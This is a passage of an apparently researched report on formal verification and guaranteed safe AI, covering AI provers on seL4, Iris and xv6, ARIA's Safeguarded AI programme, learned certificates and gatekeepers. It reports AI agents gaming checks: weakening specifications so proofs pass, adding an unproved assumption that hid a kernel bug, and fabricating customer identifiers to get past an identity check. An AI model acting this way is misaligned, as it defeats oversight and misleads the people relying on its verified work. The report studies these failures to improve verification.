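for some constant c. If the specification splits into k equal modules, each has size S/k and costs c(S/k)², which is V/k². All k modules together cost k × V/k², or V/k. Splitting a system into ten modules would therefore cut the cost of proof to a tenth.

seL4's specification is 4,900 lines long, and people wrote 165,000 lines of proof for it in about 11 person-years. By the square rule, a specification ten times as long would need 100 times as much proof, or 16.5 million lines and 1,100 person-years. If it divided cleanly into ten modules the size of seL4, the total would be only ten times seL4's, or 110 person-years.

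Systems rarely divide cleanly. Heiser notes that the modules' specifications will almost certainly be longer in total than the original specification, and that someone must also prove that the modules together satisfy the overall specification. If splitting makes the total specification g times as long, verifying the modules costs g²V/k. With g = 2, the ten modules cost 40 times as much as seL4 instead of ten times, not counting the proof that they work together.

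Engineers could hardly split seL4 itself into modules, because its parts are so closely connected. Heiser jokes that a microkernel is what remains of a kernel after the easy parts are removed, and says every supposedly simpler or more modular rival he has seen gave up generality, speed or both. A power grid may be easier to divide, because it consists of substations and lines with known connections. But a fault in one place can overload equipment far away, so the proof of each module would need strong assumptions about the others.

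These estimates stretch a result about single lemmas to whole systems. A larger system might have more lemmas instead of larger ones, in which case the cost would grow only in proportion to its size. Heiser's figures for other verified systems allow a rough check. If proof length depended only on the square of specification length, the last column here would be constant:

| System | Specification (thousand lines) | Proof (thousand lines) | Proof divided by specification squared |
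|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a microkernel | 4.9 | 165 | 6.9 |
| SeKVM, the core of a virtual-machine monitor | 1.7 | 24 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS, a multi-core kernel | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |
| Ironclad, applications that an automatic solver checked | 3.5 | 33 | 2.7 |

The first two agree well, but CertiKOS needed about seven times as much proof as seL4 relative to the length of its specification. The engineers on Paris Métro line 14 proved a program about ten times as long as seL4 with only seven person-months of manual proof. The factor of 100 is therefore a reason for caution about systems whose parts all depend on one another, but it is a poor forecast for any particular project.

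### AI provers on finished projects

Researchers usually test an AI prover by taking a theorem from a finished project, deleting its proof and asking the AI to write a new one. The proof assistant then accepts or rejects the result.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model, AutoReal, on 660 theorems from all ten parts of the seL4 proof. AutoReal proved 341 of them, or 51.67%, with up to 256 attempts at each. The best earlier result on seL4, for a different selection of theorems, was 27%. Among the larger groups of theorems, AutoReal did worst on those that connect seL4's design to its C code, proving 13 of 46. The researchers also supplied the definitions and lemmas that the human proofs had used, and finding such facts in a very large library is a good part of a proof engineer's job. On one group of 105 theorems, AutoReal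 proved 57 with this help, but a version without it proved only 24.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. Sledgehammer, an older automatic prover, proved 40.3% on its own. The system's model proposes many possible next steps, and Isabelle runs each one. Other tools discard any result that has a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

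The theorems the system proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, it proved about 20%. This is roughly what the square rule predicts, since a few large statements account for a large share of the proof.

Both groups used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as a general coding agent to prove lemmas in Iris, a logic for verifying programs whose parts run at once and share memory. With no human help after the start, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, 79% of them at the first attempt. The hardest took 4.7 hours, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time. Earlier AI systems for the same proof assistant had proved between 12%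 and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which were mostly easier.

Kan and colleagues also ran the agent on part of an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. The translators had restated 49 Rocq lemmas as 72 smaller ones in Lean, and the agent proved 90% of these at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the originals. Under the square rule, this split should have cut the total work by about a third, but the total time fell by only about 4%, from 149 seconds for each of 49 lemmas to 97 seconds for each of 72. One comparison across two proof assistants is weak evidence, but it suggests that engineers can't assume the rule for human proofs holds for AI.

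### Could the provers have memorised the answers?

seL4 and Iris have been public for years, so a model may have seen the deleted proofs in training. Zhang and colleagues report that 93.55% of AutoReal's successful proofs differ from the published ones. He and colleagues found that their system's proofs resembled the human ones less as the proofs got longer, whereas a system that recited from memory should resemble them at every length. Even among proofs of one or two lines, only 16.7% were identical. Their system also proved 67.6% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that they had left out of its specialised training.

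Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and from the project's history. Their best evidence that it did not reproduce existing proofs is the 72 Lean lemmas, which had never been proved in Lean. But the corresponding lemmas had been proved in Rocq, and the agent could have remembered those proofs and rewritten them in Lean.

These checks make word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have remembered the idea of a proof and expressed it differently. All three tests also gave the AI the statement of every lemma, which is more valuable than an old proof. In seL4's first stage of proof, most of the effort went into invariants, and people had to discover each one before they could prove it. A benchmark that supplies the invariant to be proved doesn't test the ability to discover it.

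The statements to be proved also need protection. Kan and colleagues explain that an agent that can edit the file freely can satisfy the proof assistant by deleting the target lemma or replacing it with a weaker one. Their software therefore compares every finished file with the original statement, which is possible only when one exists.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a project that started without such statements. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, with the help of Claude Code agents. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, including a file system and a disk driver, and runs on eight processor cores at once. The verified version of seL4 runs on one core and leaves files and drivers to other programs. xv6's programmers had not written it with proof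 in mind. No one had verified the whole kernel before, so the agents could not have memorized a finished proof.

The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem about the kernel. The proof now has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of these, including a copy of the kernel's machine code, and agents wrote the rest.

The main difficulty with eight cores is that their steps can happen in an enormous number of orders. Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. Each reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time.

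Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended Iris, a logic in which a proof about a piece of code may use only the memory that the code owns. The lock owns the counter while no core holds the lock. A core receives the counter when it takes the lock and must return the counter to release the lock. While the core holds the lock, the proof can ignore other cores and show that an increment takes the counter from v to v + 1. A general theorem shows that if all the code obeys the ownership rules, the separate proofs remain valid in every possible order of events.

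The main theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so no one has to trust the compiler. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that must survive a power cut. Once a user does something outside its scope, such as overwriting the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer limits what appears on the screen, but the kernel still protects its own data.

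The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A computer that froze as soon as it started would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. They have not proved that every program eventually gets to run, or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another. seL4 has a proof that rules out such leaks, except those through timing. xv6 can still stop with an error when certain internal tables fill up.

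### Bugs in the kernel and in the model

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its text-search program. Several surfaced when the proof could not establish that code owned the data it used. For example, when xv6 cleaned up after a finished program, it changed the record of which program had started the finished one without taking the lock that protects this record. The proof could not continue because the code didn't own the record.

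Another bug suggests a limit to how much work can be saved by proving modules separately. Two parts of the kernel send text to the screen, one for programs and one for the kernel's own messages. The agents proved each part correct separately, but each proof assumed that its part had sole ownership of the same device. The conflict appeared only when the agents tried to combine the proofs. In the real system, the two parts could have overfilled the device's buffer.

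The researchers found some bugs before proving anything. While specifying the command that stops a program, they noticed that a request to stop program number 0 would kill some future program as soon as it started. This bug violated none of the kernel's rules for its own data, so a proof that the kernel follows those rules would not have caught it.

The model of the hardware had faults as well. The kernel proof relies on Sail, the formal description of RISC-V processors maintained by the standard's organisation. In Sail's model, one core could restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted, which the model's developers agreed was a mistake. When the agents later moved the whole proof to Lean, they found a second bug, in Sail's translation to Lean.

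Kaashoek and Zeldovich also wrote 77 tests to compare their model of the complete computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. The tests exposed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model had assumed that the disk carries out requests in the order they arrive, while the emulated disk could reorder them. The researchers corrected the model and had to change the proof about the disk driver. They could find such errors because they had something to compare the model with. The builders of a power-grid gatekeeper could check their model against recordings and test equipment, at least for conditions that have occurred before.

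### What readers must trust, and what the work cost

Readers can rely on the result without reading the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them, but they do need to trust the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning. Kaashoek and Zeldovich count 4,627 lines of these definitions in their own project, of which about 3,000 describe the computer and about 1,600 describe what the commands may print. Sail's model of the processor adds about 21,000 more.

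The 4,627 lines are less than 0.3% of the whole development, but they are about 70% as long as the kernel, so someone who doubted the kernel could have read all of its code in not much more time. Definitions of correct behaviour are usually easier to judge than code that has to work on eight cores at once, and other projects can reuse the description of the computer. Even so, the proof saves a human reader much less work than its length suggests.

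Two researchers worked for 102 days, or less than seven person-months, compared with about 11 person-years for the seL4 proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the project also rented some computers. This comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they should. Iris and Sail already existed, while the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools. Kaashoek also helped write xv6, and both researchers had verified file systems before, so few people could have directed the agents as well.

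The agents reduced the work needed for later changes even more. One new feature in seL4 had taken about a person-year to re-verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time. The longest took about 12 hours, because a new check in the code also changed a specification.

In April 2025 Heiser wrote that he didn't expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon. The xv6 proof makes that forecast look too pessimistic, though xv6 is a different kind of kernel and he might not accept it as an example. Even if the square rule applied to AI agents, 100 times the subscription cost of the xv6 proof would be about $300,000, less than the yearly cost of a few engineers. Checking might become the bigger problem. A full check of the xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes, and a proof 100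 times as long would take more than five days to check on the same machine.

### What the agents needed from people

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all. Most were short instructions to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, the researchers told the agents which concepts to use, because the agents were bad at choosing them.

The file system is the clearest case. The agents first described every operation by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They completed the work after the researchers made them define file records, directories and a tree of directories, and write the specifications in those terms. The agents also needed people to decide which parts of the kernel should own which data, but they wrote the proofs well once someone had decided.

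Several times an agent kept adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attributed this to having set a task they did not yet fully understand. They stopped the agent, discarded its work and wrote a more precise goal. For three parts of the kernel they needed three attempts. In another case, an agent that could not prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not detected.

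Revising specifications took longer than anything else. Strengthening the specification of one operation can require changes to many existing proofs. When the researchers began to prove the "hello world" theorem, they found that the kernel's specifications were too weak to support it. They discovered the gaps one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour.

Agents could speed up this work as well as slow it down. When the researchers were unsure of a specification, they asked an agent to prove it and learned from where the proof failed. One agent had been stuck for two days on a difficult part of the kernel when two others reviewed its design. The design went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Proof attempts that take little human effort can therefore help people find out what they have left undecided,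 as formal specification did in the British Aerospace trial.

The most worrying episode concerned crash safety, which means that a power cut never corrupts the file system. Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the documents of all finished tasks, and it replied that the crash-safety task was unfinished. An agent had proved a theorem about crash safety, and Rocq had accepted it, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarted after each power cut with a fresh copy of the original disk. A fresh disk has no damage from the crash, so the theorem did not show whether the kernel protected the files.

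One of the project's design documents already mentioned the problem, but only as one item in a long list of details that the researchers hadn't read in full. They have since replaced the theorem with one that starts from the disk as the crash left it. A check like the one Tomb and Joshi developed for Dafny might have exposed the problem earlier, because the original theorem would not have depended on how well the kernel repaired a damaged disk.

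Weak specifications inside the kernel are less dangerous. If the specification for reading a file guaranteed only that some bytes come back, no one could use it to prove that a program prints the file's actual contents, and someone would notice the weakness. No later proof depended on the crash-safety theorem, and none would depend on a gatekeeper's safety specification. The gatekeeper's builders could follow the "hello world" example and try to prove concrete consequences that people already understand, for instance that no approved plan cuts power to a hospital. Each such proof would test the specification, though only on consequences that someone had thought of.

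### Mathematics, where the statement comes first

When people formalise known mathematics, they start from a statement that others have already agreed on. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Anyone who knows a little of the formal language can confirm in a minute that a proof is about the right statement.

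AI provers do well under these conditions. Kan and colleagues' agent also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, which are sets of strings that very simple machines can recognise. An earlier AI prover had proved barely one in eight of them.

Later work on xv6 supports the same conclusion. After finishing the proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate all of it into Lean. The translation took far less supervision than the original work, and the Lean version was about half as long. The agent had both the settled specifications and a finished proof to follow, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

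Some of the smaller proposals for guaranteed safe AI would have a similar advantage. An AI that translates programs from C into Rust has to preserve their behaviour, a requirement people can largely specify in advance. A gatekeeper for a power grid is more like xv6, since its builders would probably discover what the specification should require while trying to prove that the gatekeeper meets it. The builders of a general gatekeeper would have to work out a specification of "harm" in the same way, without the kind of long experience from which Kaashoek and Zeldovich knew what a file system should do.

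### Poor work that a proof checker accepts

If AI systems write or review the specifications, people need a way to check the quality of that work. Early in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept each function's specification, definitions and proof in a single file. AI agents often changed a specification to make the proof easier, or redefined its terms so that it guaranteed less, and sometimes nothing.

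The researchers attributed this to confusion about the rules, and found that keeping specifications and proofs in separate files made it clearer to the agents what they should not change. An AI system trying to get a weak gatekeeper approved could make the same changes deliberately, and separate files wouldn't help if it also wrote the specifications.

A proof assistant protects people from only some of the ways an AI could underperform. It rejects a false proof, whatever the reason for the mistake. If the AI gives up on a proof it could have found, people can see that the proof is missing, though they may wrongly blame the design. But if the AI leaves a dangerous case out of the specification or the world model, the proof becomes easier and the proof assistant accepts it.

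The crash-safety theorem shows that this can happen without any intention to mislead, since an agent had even written the problem down. Builders of a gatekeeper could measure how well their AI reviewers detect such faults by removing known requirements from a specification and counting how many of the omissions the reviewers find. But the builders can remove only requirements they know about, and the reviewers may do much worse on ones nobody has thought of.

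## Attempts to build guaranteed safe AI so far

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, has made the largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to use an AI system on something like a power grid, with a proved limit on the risk. ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have trained such systems and moved the programme's main applications to cybersecurity. The new projects will therefore mostly test the smallest-scale proposal, the verified software component.

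### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts and aimed each at a claim that sceptics make:

| Part | Sceptics' claim | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification wouldn't pay | A learned controller, tested in simulation, with proved risk limits and better results than uncertified controllers |
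| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI even if it existed | An organisation that keeps one in everyday use |

The scaffolding needed a mathematical language for joining models from different fields. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, so a model of an epidemic might have to connect to a model of the grid. Dalrymple didn't want people to fix in advance what kinds of things the world contains, which had been the approach of early AI projects like Cyc.

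For the machine-learning part, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation with strict security. Up to five teams first got 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals. According to ARIA, the main phase would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

The applications part also had two phases. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for the first and planned £8.4 million for the second, about a year later. Dalrymple looked for fields that had an existing controller to compare against and problems of many sizes, from trivial to too large for present methods. The final demonstration had to beat current operations on performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

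The demonstration also had a political purpose. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model of governments and companies that must choose between racing to build superhuman AI without restrictions and using it only inside verified systems. Restraint reduces their profits for as long as it lasts. In the model, an agreement can hold if the period of restraint is short enough, and the verified systems earn enough in the meantime, that no party gains by being the only one to leave. He aimed for a period of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth. A working grid controller would be early evidence that restrained AI could earn that much.

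### How the plan changed

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, close to the deadline for applications to its main phase. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear in ordinary commercial models, so a special team to develop them was worth much less. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, its chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. The chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the scaffolding, now called tooling.

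Later, in 2026, ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications work for physical domains but let the first-phase projects finish. Dalrymple had hoped that people would reach powerful AI through gatekeepers instead of general chat services. This assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. If anyone can use the same model without a gatekeeper, putting one on the power grid's own AI does not stop an attacker from using another copy to attack the grid.

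Ammann took over as programme director in 2026 and published a new thesis in May. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. This means strengthening the systems that a malicious person or AI might attack. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send signals that once had their own wires. He also pointed out that software projects get feedback faster than physical ones, which is an advantage if AI may soon change society.

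### The programme since May 2026

The tooling covers four areas. Mathematicians are working on the common modelling language, and Ammann compares its hoped-for role to that of the relational model of 1970, which underlies most business databases. Engineers are designing a database that lets many AI agents work on proofs at once and accepts a theorem only with its proof. A third group studies how people can write and audit specifications when agents produce far more than anyone can read. The fourth area covers who should decide which risks are acceptable and how one organisation can trust another's proof.

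ARIA then offered £20 million for applications in cybersecurity. It expects to fund three to six building teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent team of attackers. The builders work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and picking a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, much as the red team in DARPA's HACMS programme had the helicopter's source code.

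ARIA argues that an attack over a network consists only of data sent to a program, so if engineers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have nothing to exploit. This argument doesn't cover deceived staff, misconfigured systems, supplier products that attackers have altered, or leaks through physical effects. ARIA cites an estimate that the attacks the argument covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the losses. ARIA also concedes that a specification may be incomplete and an assumption may fail in use, which is why it wants attackers to test the software.

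The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. In early December ARIA still planned to name the teams "in the coming months", so outsiders cannot yet judge their work. A team that started on time would have time for about eight cycles before the end of November 2027.

Ammann lists several questions the programme has yet to answer. One is whether leading AI systems will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters because the programme also wants AI to help write models and specifications, where no proof checker can catch an omission. Another is how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether that would justify another call for applications in 2027. She also asks who will maintain the free tools after the funding ends, and how companies can sell verified products without weakening the assurance that makes them valuable.

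SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* invites engineers to apply but warns that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

### Failure or early correction?

Compared with the failed projects in aviation and policing, ARIA changed course early and lost little money. The FAA spent $2.6 billion on the Advanced Automation System before restructuring it. ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of its programme after paying for proposals but before awarding the £18 million. The original schedule had left applications until last, but Dalrymple had already moved their first phase forward after early feedback, so that users' needs could shape the tools. The FAA reportedly asked its controllers about the design only after IBM had begun work.

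The case for calling the programme a failure starts from the three claims that Dalrymple set out to refute. The machine-learning part was meant to refute the second by producing a learned controller with proven risk limits, but ARIA cancelled it before anyone could build one. Better commercial models can do some of the work, such as drafting world models and searching for proofs, but they don't by themselves provide a trained and verified grid controller. ARIA's stated reason therefore covers only part of what it cancelled. The cancellation also ended the planned test, in physical domains, of the third claim, that nobody would use such a system.

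The standard for success has also fallen. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a demonstration that beat existing operations in a valuable industry and helped to bring about international agreement. In 2026 Ammann's narrow definition of success is a set of credible demonstrations on important systems, and the tools used to produce them. It is hard to show that a programme has failed when it can redefine its goals in this way. ARIA might also have spotted earlier that its political strategy depended on dangerous models staying closed.

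The change looks financially sound, because it would have been a poor use of £18 million to pay a new institution to spend two years developing abilities that commercial models were about to have. But by ARIA's own account, the political plan of 2024 failed because the world didn't develop as the plan assumed. ARIA stopped before testing the engineering plan for physical gatekeepers, so the £59 million programme can't fairly be counted as another collapsed specification-first project or cited as evidence that the approach works beyond software.

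### What the funded projects have produced

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, including "Event Structures as World Models" and "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic". ARIA says the projects are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven of them as active and at least seven as closed.

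In the first phase of the applications part, Dalrymple wanted teams to find out what users needed and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's tools were ready. ARIA had invited proposals in fields including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The first phase was not meant to put a gatekeeper into service in any of them. That would have had to wait for the later phase, which ARIA dropped.

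The project that ARIA presents most fully is SAILS, which is led by a start-up called HASH and covers supply chains for medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. In May 2026 HASH reported that it was working with companies on pilots in the chemical and drug industries. Its platform did not yet include the probabilistic proofs of safety that would make this guaranteed safe AI, but HASH said it hoped to add them.

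HASH has also built an editor for Petri nets, a kind of diagram that suits such processes. In a Petri net, tokens sit in places, and an event can happen only if the places it draws on contain the right tokens. For example, the event "load the lorry" might need one token from "batches in the cold store", one from "passed quality tests" and one from "lorries at the gate". If only a successful test can create a token in "passed quality tests", then the number of batches loaded can never exceed the number of tests passed. This property is easy to prove, but it doesn't prevent a worker from loading an untested batch using another batch's result, because the tokens don't record which batch passed which test. The modeller would have to attach an identity to each token to rule this out. Interviewing people who do the work is a good way to discover such details, which may be why the project began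 with interviews.

Other researchers are building AI agents for power grids without formal guarantees. These agents usually use established software to calculate how electricity will flow. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares several and finds that most rely on the software's results but have no separate step that checks an answer and fails safely if it doesn't pass. Adding that check would be an obvious way to start building a gatekeeper. The check would be only as good as the software's grid model, but grid operators already use and test such models.

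### World models that learn

For many physical systems no one has written an adequate model, so an AI system would have to learn one from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for learned models that come with a measured error. The learned model uses a simplified state of the world, and the error measures how far its predictions can differ from what happens. A verifier can then prove properties of the simplified model and allow for the error when applying them to the world.

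Existing estimates of this error usually assume that the system will keep meeting the same mix of situations, or that it has already explored all of them. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut, which its model predicts is safe because the training data contained no forklift trucks there. Suppose the robot spent 99% of its training steps in the corridor, where the model's error is 0.001, and 1% in the shortcut, where it is 0.5. The average error is

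0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

which looks small. But once the robot starts to prefer the shortcut, the error that matters is 0.5. Delgrange therefore wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data there.

In another approach to the same problem, called safe policy improvement, the system keeps every model consistent with its data and adopts a new plan only if it would do at least as well as the old one under all of them. In the warehouse, one such model has forklifts in the shortcut and another doesn't, so the robot stays in the corridor. The method guarantees only that the new plan will be no worse than the old one, which helps if the old one was safe. It also needs a lot of data and works mainly for small problems. Researchers have recently proved similar theorems for deep learning, but Delgrange says they still lack practical algorithms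 that use the learned model to choose actions.

Some learned models are already useful as monitors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a system called ProbGuard that learns from an agent's past runs how likely it is to move from each situation to the next. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the current run will end in a violation, and intervenes if that probability is too high. In tests on automated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without a false alarm. In tests with household agents, it cut unsafe behaviour by about 65%, leaving about a third of it.

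Delgrange also proposes having a language model write world models as short programs that a verifier can analyse. When the robot finds a corridor blocked, for instance, the language model would write a new description of the warehouse, and the verifier would check it for conflicts with the specification. This could speed up the slowest part of the work. But the verifier compares the program only with the specification, and a program that leaves out the forklifts may well satisfy that specification. The robot can discover the omission only by observing the warehouse or asking someone who works there.

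### Neural certificates

Even with a good model of a physical system, proving that a neural network controls it safely can be extremely hard. One approach is to look for a certificate, a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function.

Let x be the difference between a power grid's frequency and its target, and y a measure of the imbalance between supply and demand. Suppose that, with a certain controller, each step changes them to

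x′ = 0.9y and y′ = −0.9x

Starting at x = 1 and y = 0, the grid moves to (0, −0.9) and then to (−0.81, 0). The frequency error falls from 1 to 0 and then grows again to 0.81, so we can't prove that the grid settles down by showing that x always gets smaller. But take V = x² + y². After one step,

V′ = 0.81y² + 0.81x² = 0.81V

so V shrinks by 19% every time, whatever the state. V is a Lyapunov function: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. The grid must therefore approach its target, and we know this without simulating a single run.

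The same function can prove safety. Suppose that equipment fails if x goes above 2 or below −2, and that the grid always starts with V at most 1. Since V never grows, x² stays at or below 1, and the equipment never fails. Engineers call V − 1 a barrier function because it is zero or less at every starting state, never becomes positive from there, and is positive at every dangerous state. For the water tank, the barrier function was x − 10.

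Nobody can guess such a function for a grid with thousands of variables and a neural network in control. Engineers can train a second neural network to be the function instead:

1. They sample many states and train the network until its output falls after each step from those states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state where the output doesn't fall.
3. If the verifier finds one, they add it to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

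The second step makes this a proof rather than a test, since a network that behaves well on the samples may still fail between them. As with CompCert's register assignments, nobody has to trust the program that found the answer.

Certificates can also provide the probability bounds that guaranteed safe AI requires. If the function B is never negative, is at least 1 at every dangerous state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next, then the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most B's starting value. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. For example, suppose the number of faults in a plant goes up or down by one each hour with equal probability, stays at zero once it gets there, and is dangerous at 100. If B is the number of faults divided by 100, it doesn't change on average, so a plant that starts with one fault has at most a 1% chance of ever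 reaching 100. A starting value of one in a million would give the kind of bound that Dalrymple and colleagues want, and it would hold for all time rather than for a fixed number of steps.

However, Delgrange points out that current methods either assume an accurate model of the surroundings that affect safety, need the system's equations to be fully known and smooth enough for training, or don't scale to large problems. The toy grid shows why the model has to be accurate. Let r be the distance of the state from its target, so that r² = V, and suppose that changes in the wind can push the state by up to 0.1 at each step. The next distance is at most 0.9r + 0.1, which is at most 1 whenever r is at most 1, so the equipment stays safe. If the wind can push the state by 0.3, a run of badly timed gusts can take x past 2 within 12 steps, even though the certificate is correct for the wind the engineers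 assumed.

Ammann nevertheless considers neural certificates promising for systems like the power grid, where writing a proof by hand may not be feasible. She wants the programme's database to store each certificate with the world model it depends on, and to return the certificate and any counterexamples to the AI agents for their next round of search.

### Translating what people want

A certificate proves that a system meets its specification, but someone still has to turn an ordinary sentence into that specification. Consider a rule for a bank's AI agent: "Check the customer's identity before showing the account." A language model might translate this as

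if the agent shows the account in a run, then it also checks the customer's identity in that run

This formula is valid and mentions both of the right actions, but an agent that shows the account before checking the customer's identity also satisfies it. A better formula would prohibit the agent from showing the account until it has checked the customer's identity. Even that wouldn't specify whether the check must be for the same customer or whether it must succeed.

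Dantas and colleagues found that language models write syntactically valid formulas far more reliably than correct ones. In several studies of translation into temporal logic, the usual language for rules about the order of events, over 90% of the formulas were valid. The clearest evidence about meaning comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models describe the starting situation and goal of planning problems in a formal language. GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct one. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

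GPT-4o came out in 2024, and current models may do far better, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. They still show that correct syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning. In that test, 71 of every 100 descriptions would have passed a syntax check but misled anyone who relied on them. If a verifier then confirms that a plan satisfies the wrong formula, people may trust the plan more than if nobody had checked it.

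Planetarium could measure these errors because it had a correct answer to every problem. Someone who writes a new safety rule has nothing to compare it with. One system in the survey, NL2Spec, therefore asks its user about ambiguous phrases, and another splits complicated requirements into simpler ones. Both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them. One of Ammann's goals is to show people unexpected cases that a formula allows. Most bank managers couldn't read the formula above, but if a tool showed them a run in which the agent displays an account and then asks who the customer is, they would spot the mistake at once. This depends on the tool happening to pick a revealing case, and a specification of harm could have an enormous number of cases to choose from.

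### When a gatekeeper says no

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its tasks correctly and safely. In one study discussed in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, agents carried out customer transactions in a simulated environment with written rules. A monitoring system blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax".

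The agents often responded to a refusal by looking for another unsafe way to reach the same goal. Some made up customer identifiers to get past an identity check. A 94% success rate also offers less protection when an agent keeps trying. If an agent tries 20 unsafe actions and each has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. A gatekeeper that requires a sound proof would block any action that breaks its specification under its model. But the task could still go unfinished, and an agent that keeps trying may find an action that the specification wrongly allows.

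A system called Agent-C had much better results. While the language model is still writing its next instruction, Agent-C checks it against rules about the order of actions and steers the model towards a permitted instruction, rather than rejecting the finished one. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the agent's usefulness score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. So the verifier tax isn't inevitable, at least where someone has already written clear rules for a limited set of actions. This suggests having a gatekeeper offer a safe alternative with each refusal, but a hostile AI would learn a little more about the gatekeeper's limits from every such response.

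None of this evidence is very strong. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty, and the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study. One person selected the papers for the survey, and a later check found ten earlier studies that three of the authors agreed should have been included. The systems in the surveyed studies are also mostly small. Existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can take hundreds. None of the 38 studies combines sound proofs with completeness, large scale, correct specifications and no loss of usefulness.

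How much a safety guarantee reduces a system's usefulness also depends on what happens after a refusal. A metro train can wait, and a grid can run on its existing controls, but an AI agent rebooking a stranded passenger has no such backup. Each refusal leaves the passenger without a seat until the agent finds a permitted way to book one.

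## What distinguished the successes from the failures

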